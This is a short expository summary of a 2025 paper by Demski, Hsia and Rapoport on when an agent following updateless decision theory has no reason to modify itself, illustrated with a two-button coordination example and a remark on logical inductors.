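In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that follows *updateless decision theory*, which evaluates choices with the agent's original prior, would have no reason to modify itself. If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, it has no reason to do so as long as its reward depends only on its outward behaviour. But they consider choosing a whole policy at once unrealistic, since a powerful agent has to work out many of its decisions as they come up.

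An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability below 1/3 to pressing green the other time, it presses red.

Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also has no reason to modify itself if it has no such coordination problems. They are dissatisfied with this result because the agent's trust in itself comes from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They then look for assumptions under which the agent has to reason about its later decisions. Their theorems take the agent's prior as given, so they don't provide the starting point that a logical inductor lacks.
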